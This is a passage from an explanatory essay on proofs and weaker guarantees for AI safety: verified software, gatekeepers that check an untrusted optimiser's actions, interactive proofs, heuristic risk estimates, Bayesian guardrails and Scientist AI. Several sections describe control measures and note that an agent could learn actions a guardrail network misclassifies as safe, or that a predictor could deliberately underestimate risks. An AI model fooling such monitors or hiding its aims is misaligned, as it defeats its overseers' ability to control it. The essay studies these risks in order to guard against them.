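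| Verification tools | 3 | A signal that interrupted the tool could make it accept an incorrect program. |
| Specification | 2 | The definition of correct behaviour didn't require the system to carry out each request exactly once. |

The researchers spent more than eight months on the study and looked specifically for mistakes in the verified protocols, the rules by which the computers coordinate. They found none, whereas mature systems without proofs had many. Most of the 11 bugs in the connecting code came from wrong assumptions about the environment. One system assumed a reliable network but sent messages by a method that can lose or repeat them, so a repeated message could overwrite new data with old.

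These were three research prototypes, so the proportions may not carry over to other software. A laboratory with a proof should probably still concentrate its testing on the assumptions, because the faulty parts were only a few hundred lines long, and tests that Fonseca and colleagues aimed mainly at those parts detected 13 of the 16 bugs.

Newer cases fit this pattern. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how random tests of a verified version of zlib, a data compression program, revealed a memory error in the software that runs Lean programs. The proof relied on that software working correctly. Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code* (2026) reports five vulnerabilities in cryptographic libraries from Cryspen, a company that sells verified code. The two companies disagree bitterly about this, and Cryspen responded with an article on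 the strengths and limits of formal verification.

### What 239 theorems guarantee

AI has since made proofs much easier to produce. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, expected this because a language model can write nonsense harmlessly as long as a checker rejects it and the model tries again. In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) presented proofs that Claude had written about 123 open-source libraries in a project with Theorem, a verification company. The proofs total 180 million lines, according to Smith (2026) in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, and took a few weeks.

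The libraries come from a Google project that feeds them enormous numbers of partly random inputs through small test programs. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes what Claude proved about 239 of these entry points. For each such test program $P$,

$$\text{for every input } x \text{ under 64 MB:} \quad P(x) \text{ exits normally}$$

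which means without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion (a check that the programmer has built in). The world model is a RISC-V processor that runs $P$ as a single thread, with a fixed amount of memory and a mathematical description of how Linux behaves. Rocq, the proof checker formerly called Coq, confirmed the proofs.

Each theorem covers more than $2^{500{,}000{,}000}$ inputs, far more than any test could cover. RBC-Ukraine's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО* mentions a bug in an image decoder that years of ordinary testing had missed. The bug appears only with about 64 MB of input and more than 2 GB of memory.

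Here the specification is easy to accept, because nobody wants a library to crash, but it covers very little of what people want from a library. A decompression library that turned every file into a string of zeros would satisfy the theorem, unless one of its assertions checked the contents. The theorems also don't apply to programs that have several threads or run on a different processor.

A specification of everything a program should do is much harder to obtain. Metz, in *Cyber Defence*, points out that somebody has to write it before an AI can prove anything, and that designers can't anticipate everything that goes wrong once real people use an application. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) is about bugs that break rules which are often only implicit in a program's code. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed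 flaws* (2026) reports one experiment in which researchers gave Claude Mythos 5 old versions of several programs, containing 21 known bugs of this sort in total. In one method, the model worked through an informal proof that the code was correct. It found all 21 bugs when told which rule the code should obey, but only 8 when it had to work out the rule for itself. The model may have remembered some of the older bugs, but that would have helped it in both conditions.

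So the missing rule was the main obstacle, even for programs whose purpose is well known. People understand much less about what "a safe treatment" requires than about what a database should do.

### A gatekeeper around an unproved optimiser

If nobody can prove much about a trained network, the proof can be about something that stands between the network and the world. Tegmark and Omohundro propose having untrusted AI systems produce designs with proofs that the designs meet stated requirements. A small trusted program would check each proof and accept only designs whose proofs are valid. Their examples include computers that nobody can log into without the right credentials, AI chips that stop working outside a certain place or after a certain time, and DNA synthesisers that provably can't make certain pathogens.

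The same idea works for a system that acts continually. A gatekeeper is a simple verified program that checks each action an optimiser proposes and replaces it with a safe one if it can't show that the proposal is acceptable. The filter of Melo and colleagues does this for outputs. A gatekeeper for actions also needs a world model to work out what each action would lead to.

Imagine that the laboratory lets $S$ control the temperature of a small chemical reactor, which must never exceed 100 °C. Each minute, $S$ proposes a change of $u$ degrees. According to the world model, a temperature of $x$ then becomes

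$$x' = x + u + w, \quad \text{with } -1 \leq w \leq 1$$

where $w$ stands for unpredictable disturbances. The gatekeeper accepts the proposal if $x + u + 1 \leq 100$. Otherwise it ignores $S$ and opens a cooling valve, which sets $u$ to $-5$. If the temperature starts at or below 100 °C, it stays there. An accepted proposal can't take it above the limit, and the valve lowers it by at least 4 degrees. The proof contains nothing about how $S$ chooses $u$, so $S$ may be a network with a trillion parameters.

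However, a good optimiser makes errors in the world model more dangerous. If a hotter reactor produces more, $S$ will keep it as close to the limit as the gatekeeper allows, at about 99 °C. A disturbance of 3 degrees, which the model excludes, then takes it to 102 °C. A clumsy controller that kept the reactor around 60 °C would have stayed well below the limit after the same disturbance, even without a proof. The laboratory can demand a wider margin, say $x + u + 10 \leq 100$, and accept a lower output, but it needs to measure real disturbances to know how wide the margin should be.

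Dalrymple and colleagues call the wider family of such designs "guaranteed safe AI". They want the specification to reflect how much risk society is willing to accept, ideally after collective deliberation. They admit that neither "harm" nor "cause" is easy to define formally, though philosophers and computer scientists have proposed definitions. They suggest using several specifications at once, or a probability distribution over them, in case one is wrong. This protects against a mistake in one specification but not an omission they all share. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) committed £59 million to Safeguarded AI, a programme led by Dalrymple that set out to build gatekeepers for AI systems.

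### Dickson's objections and Omohundro's replies

In 2024 Andrew Dickson published a long criticism of both proposals, and Omohundro answered in the online discussion that followed. Dickson mainly objects that proofs are about symbols, while the dangers people worry about most involve bodies and societies, which nobody can describe precisely enough for a proof.

He gives the example of the Mars rover Perseverance, which landed in 2021. Its engineers used a formal tool to check that bugs in the landing software would not make it fail. This was useful, but they proved nothing about the landing itself. By one estimate, software accounts for about a fifth of the risk that a Mars mission fails, so even perfect software would still leave about four fifths of that risk.

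Biology is harder still. Dickson argues that proving a new virus harmless would require simulating its effects on a whole human body for years. In 2022, researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of a single very simple cell, with two billion atoms. A human body has about 36 trillion cells. Even if each were that simple, simulating a body for a year would take as much computation as almost $10^{18}$ such simulations. It would also require data on the body's starting state. Scientists at Google have mapped about a millionth of a human brain, and the data took up 1.4 petabytes.

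For society, there may be nothing definite to model. A chatbot's reply might end up in a private email or a political speech, and a true sentence can mislead people when someone quotes it out of context. Dickson also asks how the owner of a DNA synthesiser could know that a proof about its design applies to the actual machine, which might have a manufacturing defect or a hidden back door. He expects such proofs to require continual physical inspections.

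Omohundro replied that he and Tegmark don't propose to prove arbitrary things about arbitrary systems. Engineers would design systems that people can verify, and would start with fairly mundane properties, such as whether software has security holes. A synthesiser can refuse every sequence on a list of known pathogens without a model of the human body. This answer works, but the guarantee is much weaker. A theorem that the machine never makes a listed sequence doesn't imply that it never makes a dangerous one, and a powerful optimiser could look for dangerous sequences that aren't on the list.

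He also argued that physicists already know the laws behind everything in ordinary life. That may well be true, and it would partly answer Goertzel's comparison with the 1800s. But knowing the laws doesn't mean we can calculate what they imply for a patient. Engineers instead simplify and measure, and each simplification is valid only under certain conditions.

Bridges were Omohundro's best example. People have built millions of them, and very few collapse, because engineers have precise rules, tables of material properties and a good idea of when their models apply. Dalrymple and colleagues add that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, while better theory later brought the rate below 0.4% per decade. A computer could check that a design obeys all these rules. A critic objected that the rules work because engineers want their bridges to stand. Somebody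 who wanted a bridge to fall could probably build one that obeys every rule and still falls. An optimiser that only minimises cost within the rules isn't trying to make the bridge fall, but it too would look for permitted designs that no sensible engineer would choose.

Omohundro agreed that present engineering rules won't withstand powerful adversaries, and said this is why people need proofs that cover every attack available to a specified class of attackers. But whoever specifies that class may leave something out. He mentioned the Francis Scott Key Bridge in Baltimore, which collapsed in 2024 after a container ship lost power and hit one of its piers. A proof that the bridge could carry its traffic would not have ruled out this collapse if the proof's world model left out ships.

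Another participant in the discussion pointed out that protecting the world from a program is much harder than protecting a program from the world. A programmer can prove that a program has no memory errors, whatever anyone sends it. But to prove that the program never triggers an unknown bug in someone else's database by sending ordinary requests, the programmer would need a world model that includes that database and every other system the program might contact. The laboratory's claim about harm needs this harder kind of proof as soon as $S$ has an internet connection.

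Omohundro overstated Gödel's completeness theorem when he said in one reply that it guarantees a formal proof of any safety property a system really has. The theorem covers only statements that are true in every structure that satisfies the axioms. If ZF is consistent, the 215-state machine that looks for contradictions in ZF is a counterexample, because it never halts but ZF cannot prove this. His claim is easier to defend for a fixed number of steps and finitely many modelled environments, but even then the proof may be impossibly long.

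Developments since 2024 have supported Omohundro on how much work proofs take. He expected AI systems to prove theorems at the level of a human with a doctorate by 2026, and they have gone well past that. But Dickson had already granted that AI would probably help with proving, and doubted only that it would soon supply the models and specifications. The 2026 proofs about conjectures and software libraries don't resolve that doubt, because they concern mathematical objects or programs on a modelled chip.

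### Which finite tasks are suitable

The effects of a finite search can continue indefinitely. The laboratory's search ends after $T$ steps, but a patient may take the molecule for decades. Whether a proof supports a claim about benefit therefore depends more on how well people can state and model those effects than on the size of the search.

| Task | Does the specification match what people want? | Is the world model reliable? |
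| --- | --- | --- |
| Prove a given conjecture | Yes, if experts have checked the formal statement | Yes, since only the proof checker and its computer matter |
| Keep a library from crashing | Yes, as far as crashes go | Mostly, for the modelled chip and operating system |
| Keep a reactor below 100 °C | Yes | Yes, with measured disturbances and a margin |
| Refuse to make listed DNA sequences | Only for sequences on the list | Mostly, if nobody tampers with the machine |
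| Find a safe treatment | Only in part | Only in part |
| Cool the planet | No, because people want different things | Only in part, and nobody can repeat the experiment |

The tasks in the first three rows have specifications that fit on a page and that people can judge for themselves. Their environments are either artificial, like a chip, or simple enough for engineers to measure repeatedly, like a reactor. When a model of such an environment is wrong, people usually find out while the damage is still tolerable, and they can correct the model or widen the margin.

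In the search for a molecule, proof is a suitable way to show that $S$ stays on one isolated computer and outputs at most 300 bits, because this is a claim about hardware and software. Experience with seL4 suggests that such a proof would deserve considerable trust, provided that people also test its assumptions. Whether the 300 bits describe a good medicine depends on how the molecule affects patients, which is not a suitable subject for proof. A proof can help by excluding molecules that fail known tests, but the laboratory would still need a clinical trial.

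A better climate model would solve only part of the problem with the plan to cool the planet. The specification might require the average temperature to fall by one degree within twenty years. A plan could meet that requirement while causing drought in one country and improving harvests in another. The logician can't finish writing $\varphi$ until somebody has decided which losses are acceptable, and the countries concerned are unlikely to agree.

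## Guarantees weaker than proof

Even a correct proof that the reactor stays below 100 °C is worth little if somebody measured the disturbances badly. Some chance of harm always remains, and the laboratory can at least list where it comes from. If harm occurs, then the proof was wrong, or the specification allowed something harmful, or the world model left out what really happened, or the system failed within the small probability $\varepsilon$ that the theorem allows. The chance that at least one of several things happens is never more than the sum of their chances, so

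$$P(\text{harm}) \leq P(\text{proof wrong}) + P(\text{specification wrong}) + P(\text{world model wrong}) + \varepsilon$$

Suppose the chance of an error is one in a million for the proof, 5% for the specification and 2% for the world model, and $\varepsilon$ is $10^{-9}$. The bound is then just over 7%. Eliminating $\varepsilon$ would lower it by one billionth. Reducing the specification's chance of error from 5% to 4% would lower it ten million times as much, so any effort spent making $\varepsilon$ this small was wasted.

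The sum is an upper limit, and the real risk may be much lower because a wrong specification doesn't always lead to harm. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, give a formula that takes this into account. With $X$ for a catastrophe and $q$ for the chance that the safety argument is flawed, it amounts to

$$P(X) = (1-q)\,P(X \mid \text{sound}) + q\,P(X \mid \text{flawed})$$

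An expert who calculates a one-in-a-billion risk of catastrophe has calculated only $P(X \mid \text{sound})$, the probability of catastrophe if the argument is sound. If the argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and a flawed argument leaves a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe, the total risk is about one in a million, almost all of it from the possible flaw.

The hardest term to estimate is $P(X \mid \text{flawed})$. *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument* suggests starting from what one believed before hearing the argument, because a flaw should move the estimate back towards that belief. A person with one of a billion lottery tickets needn't worry that their model of lotteries is flawed, since their chance of winning was already tiny. Similarly, a failed proof makes little difference to someone who already expected powerful optimisers to be harmless,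 but it removes nearly all the reassurance the proof gave someone who expected disaster. Expecting disaster seems more sensible for a system that searches hard, because such a search tends to find whatever the specification failed to rule out.

### How often proofs are wrong

Mathematicians don't keep statistics on their errors. *The Existential Risk of Math Errors*, an essay by the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen, collects what evidence there is, mostly anecdotes and guesses. One mathematician guessed that about 1% of papers are seriously flawed, and another put the error rate at about a third. Ralph Boas, who edited *Mathematical Reviews*, reportedly thought that most new results were true but that perhaps half of the proofs were wrong.

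Encouragingly, results usually survive the discovery of errors in their proofs. Olga Taussky-Todd spent three years correcting David Hilbert's papers for a collected edition and found only one she couldn't repair. But mathematicians have a trained sense of which statements are likely to be true, and this sense may not extend beyond their own field. Nobody has had much practice at guessing which statements about powerful optimisers are true, and a laboratory eager to switch its system on has a motive to accept false ones.

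Long arguments are especially likely to contain an error. Ord and colleagues examine a safety study for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, a particle accelerator in New York State. Physicists had calculated that the chance of its turning the Earth into an exotic form of matter was below $2 \times 10^{-9}$ a year. If each of the calculation's roughly 30 steps had a one-in-10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error was about 0.3%, over a million times the calculated risk. The study did have a gap. It relied partly on the Earth's survival so far, but nobody would be left to observe a destroyed Earth. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom corrected the argument in 2005, after the collider had been running for five years, and estimated an even lower risk.

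A proof checker removes almost all errors in the steps of a proof. In the invented example, an ordinary proof with a 10% chance of being wrong would have raised the bound from 7% to 17%. The checker or the computer could still be faulty. Gwern's essay quotes an estimate by the mathematician Thomas Hales that radiation and similar causes would produce about 40 memory errors during one 77-hour calculation with 64 gigabytes of memory. Researchers repeated that calculation about five times and always got the same result. Repeating a long proof check is the obvious way to guard against such errors too.

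Independent arguments can reduce the other terms. If three safety arguments each have a 5% chance of failing, and the failures are unrelated, all three fail together in one case in 8,000. For the laboratory, one argument might be about the sealed computer, another about tests on the molecule, and a third about clinical trials. They would not be independent if all three relied on the same mistaken list of harms.

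Wei Dai, who wrote a widely used cryptography library, feared that someone would prove an AI design safe and that the proof, or its definition of "safe", would later turn out to be wrong. This still happens in cryptography after decades of research on security proofs, and he thought AI researchers would not have decades to refine theirs. When a commenter objected that proofs about ordinary algorithms fail less often, Dai replied that people can test an algorithm first, so they less often try to prove something false, and that correctness is easier to define than security. He expected friendliness to be even harder to test and define than security.

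### A known chance or a head start

In the 2008 discussion below Yudkowsky's essay *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Shane Legg and Vladimir Nesov argued about how good a chance of safety is good enough if certainty is out of reach. Legg expected that making an AI provably friendly would take longer than building the first powerful one. Most AI researchers he talked to thought that worrying about safety was "nuts", so somebody else would probably get there first without taking any precautions. He preferred a first machine that would "only probably kill us" to one that almost certainly would. He advised making the first powerful system as safe as possible, because a provably safe design would be useless if an earlier machine had already killed everyone.

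Nesov replied that provability means knowing what you are doing. If people knew that a plan had a 1% chance of success, they would already have a friendly design, though a poor one, and they should use it if the alternative was a 99.9% chance of doom. But he thought that hardly anyone ends up knowing such odds. Either people understand the problem well enough to be nearly sure of their solution, or they are guessing, and precautions based on guesses add almost nothing. He compared this to having 100 bits of a 150-bit key and finding ten more at the last minute, which doesn't help because the key still doesn't open the lock.

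Some invented numbers show where they disagree. Suppose that a careless project has a 1% chance of a good outcome. A team that insists on proof has a 2% chance of finishing first, and then a 95% chance of a good outcome. The overall chance is

$$0.02 \times 0.95 + 0.98 \times 0.01 \approx 2.9\%$$

A team that takes reasonable precautions without proof might have a 30% chance of finishing first, and then a 10% chance of a good outcome. If the chance of a good outcome is 1% when another team finishes first, the overall chance is 3.7%, which makes Legg's strategy better. But if Nesov is right that precautions nobody fully understands add nothing, the 10% falls to 1%, and so does the overall chance. Legg and Nesov mainly disagree about how much such precautions improve the chance of a good outcome. A method that could measure this without a full proof would be useful to both of them.

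### Random questions to an untrusted prover

Computer scientists have long accepted a weaker kind of proof for some mathematical claims. Suppose a company multiplies two large tables of numbers, $A$ and $B$, for a customer and reports that the product is $C$. Repeating the multiplication would take as long as before, so the customer instead picks a random column $r$ of zeros and ones and compares $A(Br)$ with $Cr$, which needs far fewer multiplications. If $C$ is wrong, the two results differ at least half the time. The chance that a wrong $C$ passes 20 independent checks is less than one in a million.

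In an interactive proof, the checker also asks the prover questions that depend on random choices. The checker is given an exact mathematical claim and either accepts or rejects it. The guarantee holds even if the prover is dishonest and has unlimited computing power. It requires only that the prover can't predict the questions and that the checker follows the rules.

One such method, the sum-check protocol, could show the laboratory that no molecule passes its test. In a tiny version with two yes-or-no choices, a molecule passes only if both answers are "yes". With 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no", the test is the polynomial $g(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$. All arithmetic is modulo 101, so only the remainder after division by 101 counts. Adding the polynomial's values for all four molecules gives the number that pass, which is 1. Suppose a dishonest prover says it is 0.

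1. The checker asks for the polynomial $g(z,0) + g(z,1)$, which really equals $z$. Its values at 0 and 1 must add up to the claimed total. The true values add up to 1, so the prover has to send a false polynomial, such as the constant 0.
2. The checker picks a random number $r_1$ from 0 to 100. The true polynomial has the value $r_1$ there, while the false one has the value 0. Unless $r_1$ happens to be 0, the prover now has to defend a new false claim.
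3. The prover sends a polynomial for $g(r_1, z)$, which must again be false. The checker picks a random $r_2$, computes $g(r_1, r_2)$ without help, and compares.

The lie succeeds with probability at most 2 in 101, because two different straight lines meet in at most one point. With 300 choices, a polynomial of degree at most $d$ in each choice, and arithmetic modulo a prime $p$, the probability is at most $300d/p$. If $d$ is 1,000 and $p$ is just above $2^{300}$, this limit is about $1.5 \times 10^{-85}$. A realistic test would need extra variables for its intermediate results, and therefore more rounds, but the chance of error would still be negligible.

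The protocol saves work only for the checker. Unless the test has special structure, an honest prover still has to add up values for $2^{300}$ molecules. These methods are more practical for a computation that a machine has carried out. A company that runs $S$ on its own computers could convince the laboratory that the output came from $S$. That would rule out a swapped program, but it wouldn't assure the laboratory about what $S$ itself does.

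People often replace the random questions with numbers computed from the prover's own messages by a hash function, a program whose output looks random, so that the whole exchange fits in a file. In 2025 Dmitry Khovratovich, Ron Rothblum and Lev Soukhanov showed how to attack a standard protocol of this kind. For any hash function, they could construct a program and a proof of a false claim about its output that the protocol would accept. The program computes the hash function itself, so it can compute the questions in advance. This is the sort of failure Dai had in mind, because the usual security proof treats the hash function as an ideal source of randomness.

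Some researchers want to extend the approach to questions with no exact mathematical form by having two AI systems debate in front of a judge with less computing power. In earlier protocols, a dishonest debater could split a question into parts so that an honest opponent would need an impractical amount of computation to find the false one. Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras published a protocol in 2025 that lets the honest debater win with about as much computation as its opponent. They had to assume that the answer doesn't depend on very small changes in the probabilities of the parts. The judge must also answer the simplest questions correctly, which would be difficult if one of them is whether a molecule is good for people.

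### Estimates from a network's structure

The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, works on what it calls heuristic arguments. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* set out the general idea of estimating a quantity by treating its parts as unrelated until someone finds a relation between them. For a neural network, the method takes the weights and a description of the inputs the network will receive, and estimates, for instance, how often the network will do something forbidden. The true figure is not guaranteed to be lower than this estimate.

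In the small network that adds $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$, if $x$ follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, a short calculation shows that each unit has an average output of $1/\sqrt{2\pi}$, or about 0.4. The network's average is therefore about 0.8. Estimating that average only by running the network on random inputs would take about 360,000 runs for a typical error of 0.001. Ten times the accuracy would take 100 times as many runs.

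The advantage could be much greater for rare failures. Suppose that $S$ takes a forbidden action only when a certain sum inside its network exceeds 6, and we estimate from the weights that this sum is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The estimated chance of failure is then about one in a billion. A million tests would almost certainly reveal no failure, and couldn't distinguish this risk from one a hundred times higher. But if two parts of the sum tend to rise together, and the true standard deviation is 1.2, failures are about 290 times as frequent as estimated. A compact proof has to allow for the worst way in which small errors could combine, whereas a heuristic estimate assumes that unrelated errors mostly cancel. A heuristic estimate can therefore give a useful figure for a large network more easily, but it is also more likely to be wrong.

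In 2024 Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton, of the Center, compared several ways to estimate the chance that a small language model produces a given rare output. One approach searches for inputs that cause the output and then corrects for having searched. Another fits a distribution to the model's internal values and extrapolates to the rare cases. Both did better than ordinary sampling. Searching did better than extrapolating, although extrapolation is more like a heuristic argument.

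A newer result concerns averages rather than rare failures. As its title indicates, *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) improves on running the network many times. (An MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is a plain network of layers like the examples above.) The method takes the weights $\theta$ of a network $M_\theta$ and a desired accuracy $\varepsilon$, and estimates

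$$\mathbb{E}_{X \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\, I_n)}\,[M_\theta(X)]$$

which is the average output when the $n$ inputs are independent normal numbers. The average squared error should be at most a constant times $\varepsilon^2$. Sampling achieves this accuracy too, but needs a number of runs that grows as $1/\varepsilon^2$. The method also works for some measures of how badly a network performs, if one treats the measure as an additional layer.

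The weights in this problem are random numbers with variance $2/n$, as in a network before training. The accuracy is averaged over such networks, so the estimate for any one of them may be far off. The laboratory is asking about a trained network, and training makes the weights depend on one another in ways that reflect the task. The paper shows that reading the weights can work better than running the network, which was not obvious, but it shows this only for untrained networks, which have not learned to do anything dangerous.

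### The most cautious plausible theory

Another kind of guarantee uses many world models instead of one. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) considers a system that assigns each of several theories about the world a probability before seeing any data, called the prior, and updates it as data arrive to get the posterior. Given the theories with their priors, the data, and a proposed action, the system outputs an upper limit on the chance that the action causes a specified harm.

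Suppose that the laboratory wants to heat its reactor faster and has four theories about the reaction, which it considered equally likely at first. After some experiments, the invented figures are:

| Theory | Posterior | Chance of an explosion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 60% | 0.1% |
| B | 30% | 0.2% |
| C | 9% | 20% |
| D | 1% | 90% |

The average, weighted by the posteriors, is 2.8%. But this average is no guarantee, because if theory C is true, the chance is 20%. The cautious approach keeps every theory $i$ for which

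$$P(i \mid D) \;\geq\; \alpha \times (\text{total posterior of theory } i \text{ and all likelier ones})$$

where $D$ is the data, and takes the highest chance of harm that any of them gives. With $\alpha = 1.2\%$, theories A, B and C remain, and the limit is 20%. With $\alpha = 0.2\%$, theory D remains too, and the limit is 90%.

The theorem is that if $\alpha$ is smaller than $\delta$ times the prior of the true theory, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the limit holds at every moment for every proposed action. The proof starts from the fact that the inverse of the true theory's posterior never rises on average. By an argument like the one about fair games, the chance that it ever reaches $1/\delta$ times its starting value is at most $\delta$. So with probability at least $1-\delta$, the true theory's posterior always stays above $\alpha$. Since the posteriors add up to 1, the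 true theory then meets the condition for being kept, and the highest chance of harm on the list is at least the true one. In the example, each theory has a prior of 25%, so $\alpha = 1.2\%$ gives 95% confidence, and $\alpha = 0.2\%$ gives 99%.

This guarantee requires one of the theories to be exactly true, but it doesn't require the data to be independent samples or the AI to leave its surroundings unchanged. The system also has to be very cautious when the true theory has a low prior. If a theory that takes 1,000 bits to write down has a prior of $2^{-1000}$, then 95% confidence requires $\alpha$ to be below about $5 \times 10^{-303}$. The rule would then exclude hardly any theories, and the system would have to refuse almost every action.

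Bengio and colleagues saw the same trade-off in a small experiment. An agent chose among ten actions with unknown average rewards, about which there were 1,024 theories. A reward above a certain threshold caused an explosion and ended the episode, which lasted at most 25 steps. A guardrail blocked actions whose estimated chance of an explosion was too high. Over 10,000 episodes, a very small $\alpha$ led to few explosions but little reward, because the guardrail blocked nearly every action. An $\alpha$ close to 1 led to frequent explosions. At values in between, the guardrail performed about as well as one that used the weighted average, sometimes better and sometimes worse.

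Even a guardrail that used the true theory often failed if it allowed a 10% chance of an explosion at each step, since 25 steps at that risk give a 93% chance of at least one explosion. Because risk accumulates over a run, the laboratory would have to divide its total acceptable risk among all the actions $S$ might take.

The researchers list further open problems, including how to compute these posteriors for realistic theories and how to search quickly enough for the most alarming plausible theory. A neural network could approximate both, but the agent might learn to find actions that the network misclassifies as safe. The theorem would then hold for the ideal calculation but not for the approximation used to guard the reactor.

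### A predictor with no stake in its predictions

The approximating network could also have aims of its own and deliberately underestimate some risks. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) argues that this is unlikely for a certain kind of training. The paper's "Scientist AI" learns to predict whether statements are true, and a guardrail uses its predictions to withhold answers that would raise the risk of harm too much. The training data distinguish "someone claimed this" from "this is true", so that the predictor learns to explain what people write instead of imitating them. Training rewards the predictor for agreeing with the ideal Bayesian answer for a fixed set of data, and never for an answer's effects on the world.

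A predictor counts as dangerous if using it behind the guardrail raises the odds of a specified harm by more than a set amount, compared with giving no answers at all. The researchers sort predictors into bands by how far they deviate from the ideal answers. Let $R$ be the largest fraction of dangerous predictors in any band before training, and $C$ the largest factor by which training increases that fraction. Then at every step of training,

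$$P(\text{predictor is dangerous}) \;\leq\; C \cdot R$$

The theorem holds because the fraction of dangerous predictors is at most $C \cdot R$ in every band, and so at most $C \cdot R$ overall. If $R$ were $10^{-12}$ and $C$ were 1,000, the chance of a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a billion. With the same $R$ and a $C$ of $10^{12}$, the bound would be 1, so the theorem would guarantee nothing.

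The guarantee therefore depends on those two numbers. Bengio and colleagues argue that $R$ is tiny because serious harm would require many wrong answers that fit together, and random errors rarely do. They expect $C$ to be moderate because training never rewards an answer for its consequences, so it shouldn't directly favour dangerous predictors. Both arguments are plausible, but they concede that nobody can compute either number in practice. Tests could show that $R$ is large by finding many dangerous predictors, but finding none wouldn't show that it is small. Generating random networks and waiting for good ones isn't a practical way to learn what fraction of good predictors is dangerous, because untrained networks almost never predict well.

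The theorem also measures harm by the ideal Bayesian predictions, not by what actually happens. If the data contain no hint that a molecule damages unborn children, an honest predictor may predict that it is safe. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), a summary from the non-profit behind the project, describes the result as a formal case that rests on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee. The result doesn't cover deliberate misuse, isolated honest mistakes, or larger systems that use the predictor to act.

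Legg's worry about timing applies here too. Rob Wiblin, introducing an interview with Bengio, reports critics' concern that Scientist AI could arrive too late to matter, because the leading AI systems are improving so fast and cost so much to match. Bengio answers that the design need not cost more and that developers could introduce it step by step. He also believes they can turn the predictor into a capable agent without losing the safety guarantees, which would remove the main commercial objection. The 2026 theorem doesn't establish that the guarantees would survive this change, since it is about a single predictor.
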